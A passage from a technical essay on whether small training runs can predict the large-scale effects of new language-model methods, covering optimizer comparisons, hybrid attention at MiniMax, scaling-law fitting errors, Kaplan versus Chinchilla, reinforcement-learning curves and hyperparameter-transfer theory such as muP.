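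Researchers overturned the early formula with better-designed experiments at moderate scale and didn't need a frontier run, so the growing advantage could have been predicted, though it wasn't. Kaplan's fitted rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens also misled people about larger models.

The later studies still give different estimates of the advantage. By Forethought's reading, one shows a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and the other a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), examines when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, in which case the gain would hardly depend on scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most studies hold the rest of the network fixed, including attention. A laboratory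 that also changes those parts cannot assume that any published formula still applies.

### Tests that missed the cost of cheaper attention

Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. To reduce that computation, MiniMax-Text-01 used a more efficient method, Lightning Attention, in some layers and full attention in others. Small versions of this hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. Haohai Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that at larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax's later model M2, whose pretraining Sun led, uses full attention throughout.

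MiniMax then devised tests for the weakness that needed less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun doubts that those tests would remain reliable at even larger scale, and says the company had not run the experiments to check. He also reports that experiments on harder tasks need far more compute to distinguish a real difference from noise. Because the training data keeps changing, a comparison made last month may give the opposite result if repeated today.

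Neither of MiniMax's accounts gives the sizes or scores of the small hybrids, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better test would have revealed the deficit. The small models may have failed multi-hop questions with either kind of attention, in which case there was no difference to measure until the models grew.

For M2, MiniMax tested a different hybrid, in which some attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives results from models with M2's full architecture, which has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active:

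| Test after pretraining | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation from reference material, one direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The model size is the same in both columns. The hybrid looks fine on short texts but much worse on long ones, so a full-size run judged only by MMLU and MATH would have misled the team as badly as a small run.

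The experiment is also limited evidence about hybrids in general, because MiniMax converted a model that had already trained with full attention, then continued training it for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Sun explains that the model had formed important attention patterns early on and later training could hardly change them. A hybrid trained from the start might do better. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, combines 24 layers of full attention with 69 layers of a method that needs less computation, according to a note in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax itself planned to use sparse attention in its next model, M3.

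Multi-query attention is a simpler example of a benefit that the usual measure doesn't capture. When a transformer generates text, each attention head (one of several copies of attention that run in parallel) in each layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

The memory saved by sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads in a layer can be calculated. A small model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers in each key or value needs about 37 megabytes to store the keys and values for 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per number. Sharing reduces this to 3 megabytes, but a saving that small hardly matters. With 96 layers, 96 heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and 100,000 tokens, sharing reduces the memory needed from about 470 gigabytes to about 5. M2 uses a compromise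 in which 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so it needs a sixth of the memory it would need without sharing.

Sanderson and colleagues judged multi-query attention by its compute-equivalent gain, which does not account for memory. Researchers can calculate the memory saving without a large run, so a run is useful only for checking how much quality the model loses in exchange.

### Training that needs a model to succeed sometimes

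Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the best candidate for a method that small runs cannot evaluate, because it needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem with probability p, and training allows k independent attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will solve about 47% of problems at least once if it gets 64 attempts at each. At a success rate of one in a million, it will solve only about one problem in 16,000. A laboratory that tried the method on the weaker model would see almost no improvement and might conclude that the method doesn't work.

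König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that researchers cannot study an emergent behaviour in models too small to show it. But the success rate may rise gradually with model size long before training becomes practical. A team could sample many attempts from several small models to measure the rate and estimate the size at which the method would start to work. It could also give small models easier problems. Neither experiment would necessarily show how good the final reasoning model would be.

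The evidence on that last question is thin. Forethought cites reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones and fail to learn the required variety of behaviour, but calls the evidence inconclusive. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages that also affect the result. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may be better performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems, which Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure.

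### Sorting the cases by cause

The cases have different causes, and most of those causes have remedies much cheaper than a validation run.

| Case | Main cause | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of 2x speed-ups over AdamW | Mistuned baseline | Tune AdamW as carefully as its rival |
| Muon's falling speed-up | Wrong functional form: a constant gain assumed | Repeat the comparison at several sizes |
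| Mixture-of-experts | Wrong functional form | Increase the data along with the model |
| MiniMax's hybrids | Wrong metric, perhaps also an ability absent in small models | Test long texts and multi-hop reasoning |
| Multi-query attention | Wrong metric | Calculate the memory use |
| Attention scores in Kimi K2 | Mechanism absent at small scale under ordinary settings | Raise the learning rate and track the scores |
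| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Mechanism absent at small scale | Measure rare successes and try easier problems |

The strong sceptical claim requires a mechanism that appears only near frontier scale, with no sign of it in smaller runs. If reinforcement learning starts to work at a thousandth of frontier compute, for example, a laboratory can study it with runs of that size. None of these cases clearly documents a mechanism that appears only near the frontier. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't qualify, because it was visible in tiny models.

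The published cases may, however, make such failures look more predictable than they are, because researchers usually write about the ones they have managed to explain. Alex Paino's remark about ideas that look good only at small scale suggests that OpenAI has seen many more such failures. Without knowing which ideas he meant, outsiders cannot tell how many of these failures came from poor tuning and how many no small experiment could have caught.

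König and colleagues also argue that small experiments can produce a prediction but cannot establish that it will hold at a larger scale, so someone has to check it with a larger run. One such check might justify many later predictions if the training recipe stayed the same. They cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite several studies in which predictions failed after the training data or other parts of the recipe changed, and a laboratory changes its recipe when it adopts a new idea.

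## What scaling-law fits can and cannot predict

When a laboratory changes its recipe, it can fit a new scaling law and use it to forecast the result of a large run. To judge a single idea this way, a team would:

1. Train the existing recipe at several small scales.
2. Tune the hyperparameters at each scale and keep the lowest loss.
3. Fit a curve to those losses, usually an irreducible loss plus a power law in compute.
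4. Repeat all of this for the new recipe.
5. Extend both curves to the compute of the final run, and convert the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain.

The first three steps, which forecast the loss of one recipe, have a good record. The 67-billion-parameter model that König and colleagues mention is DeepSeek's from early 2024, so accurate forecasts from a thousandth of the compute are not new. Reflection's forecast for Beam also succeeded.

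Choosing between two recipes takes more precision than forecasting the loss of one, because the difference between their losses is much smaller than the losses themselves. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the reducible loss is equivalent to a 1.22x error in compute. A forecast that looks accurate on a chart can therefore be too imprecise to show whether a 1.2x improvement in compute efficiency is real.

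### How errors grow with distance

Suppose two methods both have an exponent of about 0.05, and a team that already knows the irreducible loss trains each method once at 10¹⁸ FLOP and once at 10²⁰. Random variation between runs gives each measurement a standard error of about 0.5% in the reducible loss, or 0.002 in its base-10 logarithm.

At 10²⁰ FLOP, the difference between the two methods has a standard error of √2 × 0.002, or about 0.0028. Dividing by the exponent converts this to 0.057 on the log-compute scale, so one standard error in the measured gain is a factor of 1.14 in compute.

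To forecast the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, the team draws a straight line through each method's two points on a log-log plot. Lourie and colleagues give the standard regression formula for how strongly each measurement affects such a forecast. If the K training scales have log compute u₁ to u_K with mean ū, and the target is u*, the weight on measurement j is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_* - \bar{u})(u_j - \bar{u})}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar{u})^2}$$

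Here the mean is 19 and the target is 25, so the weights are 3.5 for the larger run and −2.5 for the smaller one. The forecast therefore multiplies any error in the larger run by 3.5. Combining the errors from both runs gives a standard error of 0.0086 for each method and 0.0122 for the difference between the methods. Dividing the standard error of the difference by 0.05 gives 0.243, which corresponds to a factor of 10^0.243, or 1.75.

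| Compute at which the team compares the methods | One standard error in the gain, exponent 0.05 | One standard error in the gain, exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP (measured) | 1.14x | 1.07x |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.23x | 1.11x |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.34x | 1.16x |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.75x | 1.32x |

With the lower exponent, a real gain of 1.3x at 10²⁵ FLOP would be undetectable, because the estimate would fall between 0.43x and 3.9x about 95% of the time. Gains are easier to detect with the higher exponent, which is close to what Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) measured in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*.

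Reducing random noise takes fairly little compute. Repeating every run 38 times would make a 1.2x gain at 10²⁵ FLOP stand out by two standard errors, even with an exponent of 0.05. All those runs together would use less than a thousandth of the compute of one run at the target. The team could also assume that both methods have the same exponent, which cuts the standard error to 1.10x at every scale without more training. But that assumes the gain is the same at every scale, which may be what the team needs to test.

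The harder problem is that nobody knows the irreducible loss, so the team has to estimate it from the same small runs, which contain very little information about it. Suppose the true irreducible loss is 1.7, and the reducible loss is 1.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and falls with an exponent of 0.05. Another curve, with an irreducible loss of 1.6 and an exponent of 0.0465, gives the same losses at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two curves differ by only 0.0006, about a tenth of the noise in the example, so a third run there would hardly help tell them apart. By 10²⁵ FLOP they differ by 0.014, a gap that would take 1.5 times as much compute to close.

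When a team compares two methods, a mistake it makes about both mostly cancels out, but estimating a separate irreducible loss for each method can produce a 1.5x gain where none exists.

### How far tiny models can go

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations per size. With 16, the losses were still too erratic to fit, and with 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256 combinations.

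Most other choices mattered less. The exception was lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%. Tuning separately for each amount of training data halved that error, and the method of counting parameters made little difference. A rough law was visible even without the separate tuning or the lower learning rate.

Small models need so much tuning because few combinations of hyperparameters work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The team also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, meaning the number of independent directions in which the settings affect the loss. This number fell towards one as the models grew. After M random trials, the remaining gap to the best loss shrinks roughly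 as M^(−2/γ), so halving the gap takes four times as many trials when γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many when γ is 1.

Poor tuning harms a scaling-law fit more than random noise does because it can only raise the loss, and the increase is largest in the smallest models. The fitted curve is then too steep, so the forecast for a large model is too optimistic. Repeating the same badly tuned runs would not correct this.

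Even with thorough tuning, the laws were useful only for limited extrapolation. The 268-million-parameter model was eight times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 64 times the compute, but that was still only around 10¹⁹ FLOP. To test longer extrapolations, the team fitted several curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

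Beam's success is consistent with this limit, because the forecast had to extend only about one order of magnitude beyond the top rung of Reflection's ladder. Lourie and colleagues show that tiny models obey scaling laws, but not that a laboratory could leave out the upper rungs.

### Pre-norm, post-norm and the shared floor

Their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm shows how uncertainty about the irreducible loss affects an actual decision. One of the conflicting earlier experiments, an influential 2019 study, found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training data.

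Lourie and colleagues fitted a curve for each design at 4 and 34 million parameters and kept the 134-million-parameter models for testing. They tried 128 hyperparameter combinations per size for pre-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried more than 500 at each of the two smaller sizes. Good settings became much more common as pre-norm models grew, but only slightly more common with post-norm, where many runs still ended near a second, worse loss. The team also checked that models with equal loss scored about equally on easy question-answering tests regardless of design, so it was fair to compare the designs by loss.

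Only the fits that gave each design its own irreducible loss predicted that post-norm would win at very large sizes. Fits with a shared value predicted the held-out test models about equally well, so the team's check could not settle whether it would.

A reasonable argument for sharing the value is that irreducible loss, if it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, should not depend on where a network puts its normalization layers. But a fitted value also absorbs other errors, and one design might have a higher irreducible loss than another. Poor tuning could also have contributed to post-norm's apparent win by raising the loss of its smallest models and making its curve too steep. The experiment gives good reason to prefer pre-norm at the sizes tested and a little beyond, but it does not give a reliable estimate of pre-norm's advantage at frontier compute.

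### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the cost of small mistakes

The best-known failure of a scaling-law fit concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. A common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{G}{N^{p}} + \frac{H}{D^{q}}$$

where E is the irreducible loss and the other two terms are the cost of having too few parameters and too little data. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the best N grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and the best D as C^(p/(p+q)). If p and q are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

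In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.88, or C^0.73 after adjusting for batch size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.5. They used 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP to train Chinchilla, a model with just under 70 billion parameters. For that much compute, Kaplan's adjusted formula gives an optimal size of about 800 billion parameters. Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had used similar compute. By then, laboratories had already relied on Kaplan's rule for GPT-3 and several of its successors.

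Porian and colleagues later found out what had gone wrong. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, first in Kaplan's way and then with one correction after another. These are the exponents they measured on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages:

| Training and analysis | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
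| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one AdamW setting for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's compute count left out the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. This understated the compute by about 10% in the largest models but 90% in the smallest. Kaplan also let the learning rate rise over the first 1.6 billion tokens, which was more text than the smallest models should have seen in total. The batches held half a million tokens each, so small models received only a few hundred updates. These mistakes changed the slope of the fit because they distorted the results of small models more than those of large ones.

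Hoffmann and colleagues had found the right rule but wrongly blamed the learning-rate decay, which made little difference when corrected. Their three fitting methods also disagreed, and a replication traced this to problems with the numerical fitting and to rounded figures, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). That paper confirms the Chinchilla rule itself. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies another problem in Kaplan's work, whose formula relating loss to compute omitted irreducible loss. Kaplan's exponent for that curve was 0.057, compared with 0.178 for Chinchilla's reducible loss.

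Lourie and colleagues found that the way parameters are counted hardly affects predictions of loss. This is consistent with Porian's result, which concerned predictions of the best model size. Near the best size, loss changes very little as the model grows or shrinks, so an error that barely affects the predicted loss can change the recommended size a lot.

In settling the dispute, larger experiments came before careful analysis. Hoffmann's team ran them and trained Chinchilla two years before anyone had a full explanation. Scale also made the errors less important, because in large models the output layer uses a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup is short compared with the whole run, and tuning matters less. A laboratory with enough hardware could therefore reach roughly the right answer without knowing what had been wrong.

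However, careful small experiments could have given the same answer. The final version of Porian's fit used only measurements up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and it predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Its tuning and scaling runs together used about 1/1,600 of Chinchilla's training compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules perform almost equally well at that scale, but Porian's team measured how the best model size changed with compute, and that trend was already visible in small runs.

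Porian and colleagues knew which exponent they were looking for. A team without that knowledge might have stopped at 0.60, but the data also contained a sign of a problem that such a team could have noticed. Only the fully tuned experiment produced a regular curve of lowest loss at each compute budget that extrapolated well. Porian and colleagues suggest using this regularity to test whether the hyperparameters are good. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with three times the compute of their largest earlier measurement, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

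### From loss to useful abilities

A smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in test scores. On problems that take ten steps, all of which must be right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves about one in a thousand. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Someone who saw only the first model's final answers would have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

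Performance on real tests can be even less regular, and on some it falls before it rises as models get larger. In an earlier study that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They avoid the problem by comparing models on loss, which is a fair guide to ability only while the training data stay the same.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, looked for a better way to measure small models. They tracked a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, during training. Its scores were noisy and fell on average, while larger models trained on the same data improved steadily.

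The method measures how well a small model predicts each token of a solution written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned higher probability. This measure changes smoothly even when the small model cannot yet solve the problem. Applied to a 1-billion-parameter model, it estimated the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

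This is less of a forecast than it sounds, because the team needed scores from the large model at many points in its training to learn how the small model's measure relates to them. It then tested the relationship on other points from the same runs. In a harder test, the team applied a relationship learned on one dataset to a second dataset, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The error was again low, but the team had the resources to test only one additional dataset. The method shows that small models contain more information about later reasoning ability than their test scores suggest. It has not yet predicted a frontier model's reasoning scores before the model was trained.

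### Reinforcement learning curves

Fits for reinforcement learning are newer and extend less far. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, rises as training continues. They tested models on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. Since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

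$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

A method that leads at low compute can fall behind at higher compute if its ceiling is lower. Suppose two methods both start at 30% with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and is halfway there from its starting point after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and is halfway there after 4,000. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the first method leads by 47.6% to 45.5%. Their curves cross at about 6,300 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the second leads by 59.8% to 51.8%.

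The two ceilings in this example come from Khatri and colleagues, who found that more precise arithmetic in the model's output layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other common choices, such as the order in which the model sees the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

The team's main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extended to two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas pretraining forecasts have extended to a thousand times. They also predicted only the rest of the same run, with the same model and problems. Such forecasts can help researchers abandon a poor method early, but only after they complete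 a substantial part of the run.

The ceiling, like the irreducible loss in pretraining, is hard to estimate because the early part of a curve contains little information about where it will level off. Some methods also became unstable after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and no smooth curve fitted before that point could have predicted the breakdown. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A forecast that is reliable up to a doubling of compute would not have covered that increase.

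Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted similar curves and found that the curves' reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. They also trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A curve that fits mathematics scores well would therefore be a poor guide to the model's overall value.

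Even within one subject, two measures of success can move in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt measure rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the change in the 1,024-attempt measure on a programming benchmark.

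### Why someone still has to check

König and colleagues use categories from the social sciences to separate several ways small-model experiments can mislead. Statistical validity concerns whether a result is more than noise. The 1.75x standard error in the worked example is a statistical problem that more small runs would reduce. Construct validity concerns whether the experiment measures the right thing, which is in doubt when loss is used to judge reasoning. External validity concerns whether an effect found in small models also holds in large ones, which only a larger run can check. In their view, anyone who says a scaling law exists is already claiming external validity.

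The argument is right, but it also applies to validation runs. The result of a run at a tenth of the final compute might not hold at full scale. Such a run shortens the extrapolation, which lowers the risk without removing it. A record of successful forecasts can lower the risk too, but mainly for routine adjustments to a familiar recipe, since unfamiliar methods have no such record.

A team that trains only the new recipe at full size measures that recipe's loss but must still extrapolate the old recipe's loss at the same compute. In the worked example, one run of the new recipe at 10²⁵ FLOP would reduce the standard error in the gain only from 1.75x to 1.50x. That run would be enough to detect a serious failure, but to measure a modest gain the team would have to train the old recipe at full size as well.

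## What theory has predicted in advance

A fitted scaling law extends a curve but does not explain its shape. A theory that explained the shape could show where the curve would bend and how a new recipe would shift it. To replace a validation run, such a theory must predict the large-scale result before the run, using inputs that cost less than the run. The result must also bear on a decision a laboratory has to make.

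Much good theory fails this test. The 2020 analysis of pre-norm, for example, explained old results and did not forecast a new one.

Other theories do make forecasts, but about things that labs can learn without a large run. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. If the bowl's curvature is λ, a gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only while λ is below 2/η. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes experiments in which the steepest curvature of a network's loss rises during training and then levels off near 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, a theorist can predict before training starts that it will level off near 200. This prediction holds for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, but it can't be used to determine whether a new architecture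 beats an old one.

Theory has predicted hyperparameters most successfully, where a wrong choice can ruin a large run and searching at full scale is too expensive.

### Why wider networks need smaller steps

A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for changing hyperparameters as width grows. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) worked out the rules for Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, and turned them into a practical method.

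In a hidden layer with n inputs, each of size about 1, every output is a weighted sum of those inputs. The weights start out random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the terms partly cancel and each output is also about 1 at any width.

Training upsets this balance. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size, so in the first steps every weight moves by about the learning rate η, however large or small its gradient. The directions of these moves are not random. The gradient for a weight is the input's value multiplied by an error signal that all the weights feeding that output share, so the update follows the sign of the input. When the network sees the same example again, all n changes push the output the same way:

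$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta\,(|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|) \approx \eta\, n$$

Other examples produce a weaker push, but their inputs come from the same earlier weights, so the inputs are correlated and the sum still grows in proportion to n. A fixed learning rate therefore moves the output more as the layer gets wider. To keep the movement constant, the learning rate for hidden layers has to be inversely proportional to width.

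Suppose a team finds that 0.001 is the best learning rate at width 256. If every input is +1 or −1, one step moves an output by 0.256. At width 8,192, the same rate would move it by about 8.2, far more than its starting size. Because the width has grown 32-fold, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 32, to about 0.00003, so one step again moves the output by 0.256.

μP lowers the learning rate for the hidden and output layers but not for the first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The first layer's updates do not grow with width, and a rate 32 times lower would almost stop it learning, so lowering a single rate for the whole network would not work as well. μP also starts the output layer from smaller weights and divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors instead of the usual square root of that dimension.

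With these rules, the theory predicts that the best base learning rate for a narrow model will also be close to the best for a wide one. Yang and colleagues found that this held for transformers up to width 8,192. Under the standard rules, the best rate shifted with width, and the widest model did worse than its μP counterpart even after retuning.

### What the method saves

Tuning only the small model saves compute. To find settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations on a model with 13 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, rather than 256 times. The transferred settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe. When the team copied settings from the small model without the μP corrections, training diverged.

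Their largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The resulting model beat the published model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. That comparison is not clean, because the team's rerun of the baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model was trained at higher numerical precision to avoid divergence. The evidence that the settings were good depends partly on this comparison, but the 7% figure does not.

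Some settings, such as dropout and other protections against overfitting, don't transfer because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. For batch size, Simon and colleagues cite a separate argument that the learning rate of optimizers like Adam should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large should have twice the learning rate.

In 2022 the evidence that hyperparameters transfer across depth was only experimental, and transfer failed for post-norm transformers. Later theory filled part of this gap. Each block of layers in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network needs smaller contributions from each block. For a network with L layers, one extension of the theory, Depth-μP, divides each contribution by √L, while another, CompleteP, divides it by L. Both keep training stable in the limit of infinite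 depth, but they produce different trained networks. Theory had narrowed the choice, but experiments were still needed to settle it. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that CompleteP gave better results in deep transformers.

Theory also leaves open how wide the small model must be. It must be wide enough that its best settings no longer change as width increases, but its loss must still be improving, or there would be no need for the large model. Yang and colleagues found that such widths exist but said they could not explain why. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so a laboratory has to learn from experience whether 40 million parameters are enough.

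Lourie and colleagues suggest that part of the success owes less to theory than to the tolerance of large models, which lets several rival transfer methods work reasonably well. When they tried to model how the best settings change with size, the assumption that they don't change was already a strong baseline. This tolerance has limits, since BERT-large diverged with uncorrected settings.

### Telling a weak method from a badly tuned one

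μP says how to train a large model with a given method, and says nothing about whether the method is any good. It can, however, remove a bad reason for rejecting one. Qiu and colleagues applied it to the matrix-based optimizers whose advantage over AdamW had seemed to shrink as models grew.

The right rule for scaling the learning rate with width differs between optimizers. Muon rescales each update so that it cannot stretch an input vector by more than a fixed factor. In a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, this keeps the change in output constant as width grows, so the learning rate should stay the same. A team that used Adam's rule for Muon would set the learning rate 32 times too low after a 32-fold increase in width. Qiu and colleagues say that some large studies of Muon used Adam's rule, and others matched the typical size of Adam's updates, which is also wrong by their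 derivation.

With the derived rules, Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, trained models about 1.4 times as efficiently as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage held from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard rules, the advantage quickly vanished as models grew. So a gain that seemed to depend on scale could be nearly constant across scales once the settings are right, and a laboratory that saw it vanish in an expensive validation run might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

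This doesn't fully settle the disagreement with Wen's team, whose models were of similar size. Qiu and colleagues suspect poor settings but concede that the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Liu and colleagues, in one of the studies whose rule Qiu's team rejects, nevertheless reported a steady 2x speed-up across models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Theory also supplied only part of the recipe. For some optimizers, the best learning rate still drifted at realistic widths, and the team needed extra steps to stabilize it, such as processing each weight matrix in blocks. For weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, they adopted an earlier suggestion to reduce it in proportion to width and confirmed by experiment that this was close to optimal. Most importantly, although theory made the measurement fair, the team still had to measure both the 1.4x figure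 and the fact that it stayed level, because nobody had derived either.

### An optimizer derived from a solvable model

In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) tried to derive a scale-dependent gain mathematically. They studied a linear model that has to predict a weighted sum of many inputs but sees only random mixtures of them. The inputs shrink as a power law, with the j-th about j^(−a) in size. This model is far simpler than a language model, but its loss also falls as a power law, and the team could write down equations for the whole loss curve.

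They started from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, which steps down the gradient of each small batch. Momentum adds a running total of past gradients. They found that momentum with its usual fixed settings does not change the scaling exponents. Their method, DANA, lengthens the memory of past gradients as training goes on and reduces the momentum term's learning rate as t^(−κ), where t is the step number.

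In the equations, DANA's loss follows the same curve as SGD's, but t steps of DANA count as roughly t^(2−κ) steps of SGD. If a is 1, the best κ is 0.5, so the effective number of steps grows as t^1.5. Training for 100 times as many steps with DANA then brings as much progress as training for 1,000 times as many with SGD. If κ is too small, training diverges, and at κ = 1 DANA scales like SGD. DANA can scale better than SGD only when a is above one half.

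The team then trained LSTMs on text with a range of κ values. They found the same three regimes: divergence at low values, a better exponent in the middle, and the exponent of SGD at κ = 1. The theory had predicted this pattern from a model without language. It could not give the best κ for text, which the team found to be 0.7 by running a sweep.

This is a modest counterexample to the claim that nobody can derive a scale-dependent gain without large runs. The networks were LSTMs, and the baseline was SGD, which laboratories long ago stopped using to train language models. In simulations of the solvable model, Adam appears to scale like SGD, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that Adam's advantage over SGD in small transformers was about the same at every scale they tried. DANA's better exponent would be very valuable at frontier compute if it carried over to transformers and held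 up against AdamW, but testing that would require the kind of experiment the theory was supposed to replace.

### Does the data set the exponent?

Researchers have also tried to explain why scaling laws have the exponents they do, mostly by studying properties of the data. Bahri and colleagues (2024) relate the exponent to the data's dimension, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples vary. In a simple version of the argument, D examples fill a space of d dimensions, and the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving the gap takes 2^d times as much data. A model that interpolates between examples will therefore improve slowly with more data when d is large.

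Michaud and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, some of which are useful far more often than others. Say the k-th most common piece matters in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(1+m)), and that a model learns the common ones first. Once it has learned n pieces, the remaining loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+m)} \approx \frac{n^{-m}}{m}$$

which is a power law whose exponent m comes entirely from the data. Now imagine a better architecture that fits twice as many pieces into the same number of parameters. It matches an old model twice its size whether the old model is tiny or enormous. The curve moves down but keeps its slope, so the gain is scale-invariant.

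If theories like this are right, most architectural changes should give scale-invariant gains, which a laboratory could measure in small models. Some evidence supports this prediction. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same scaling exponent in transformers with old and new components, and they cite earlier studies in which changing the architecture or optimizer had little effect on the exponent.

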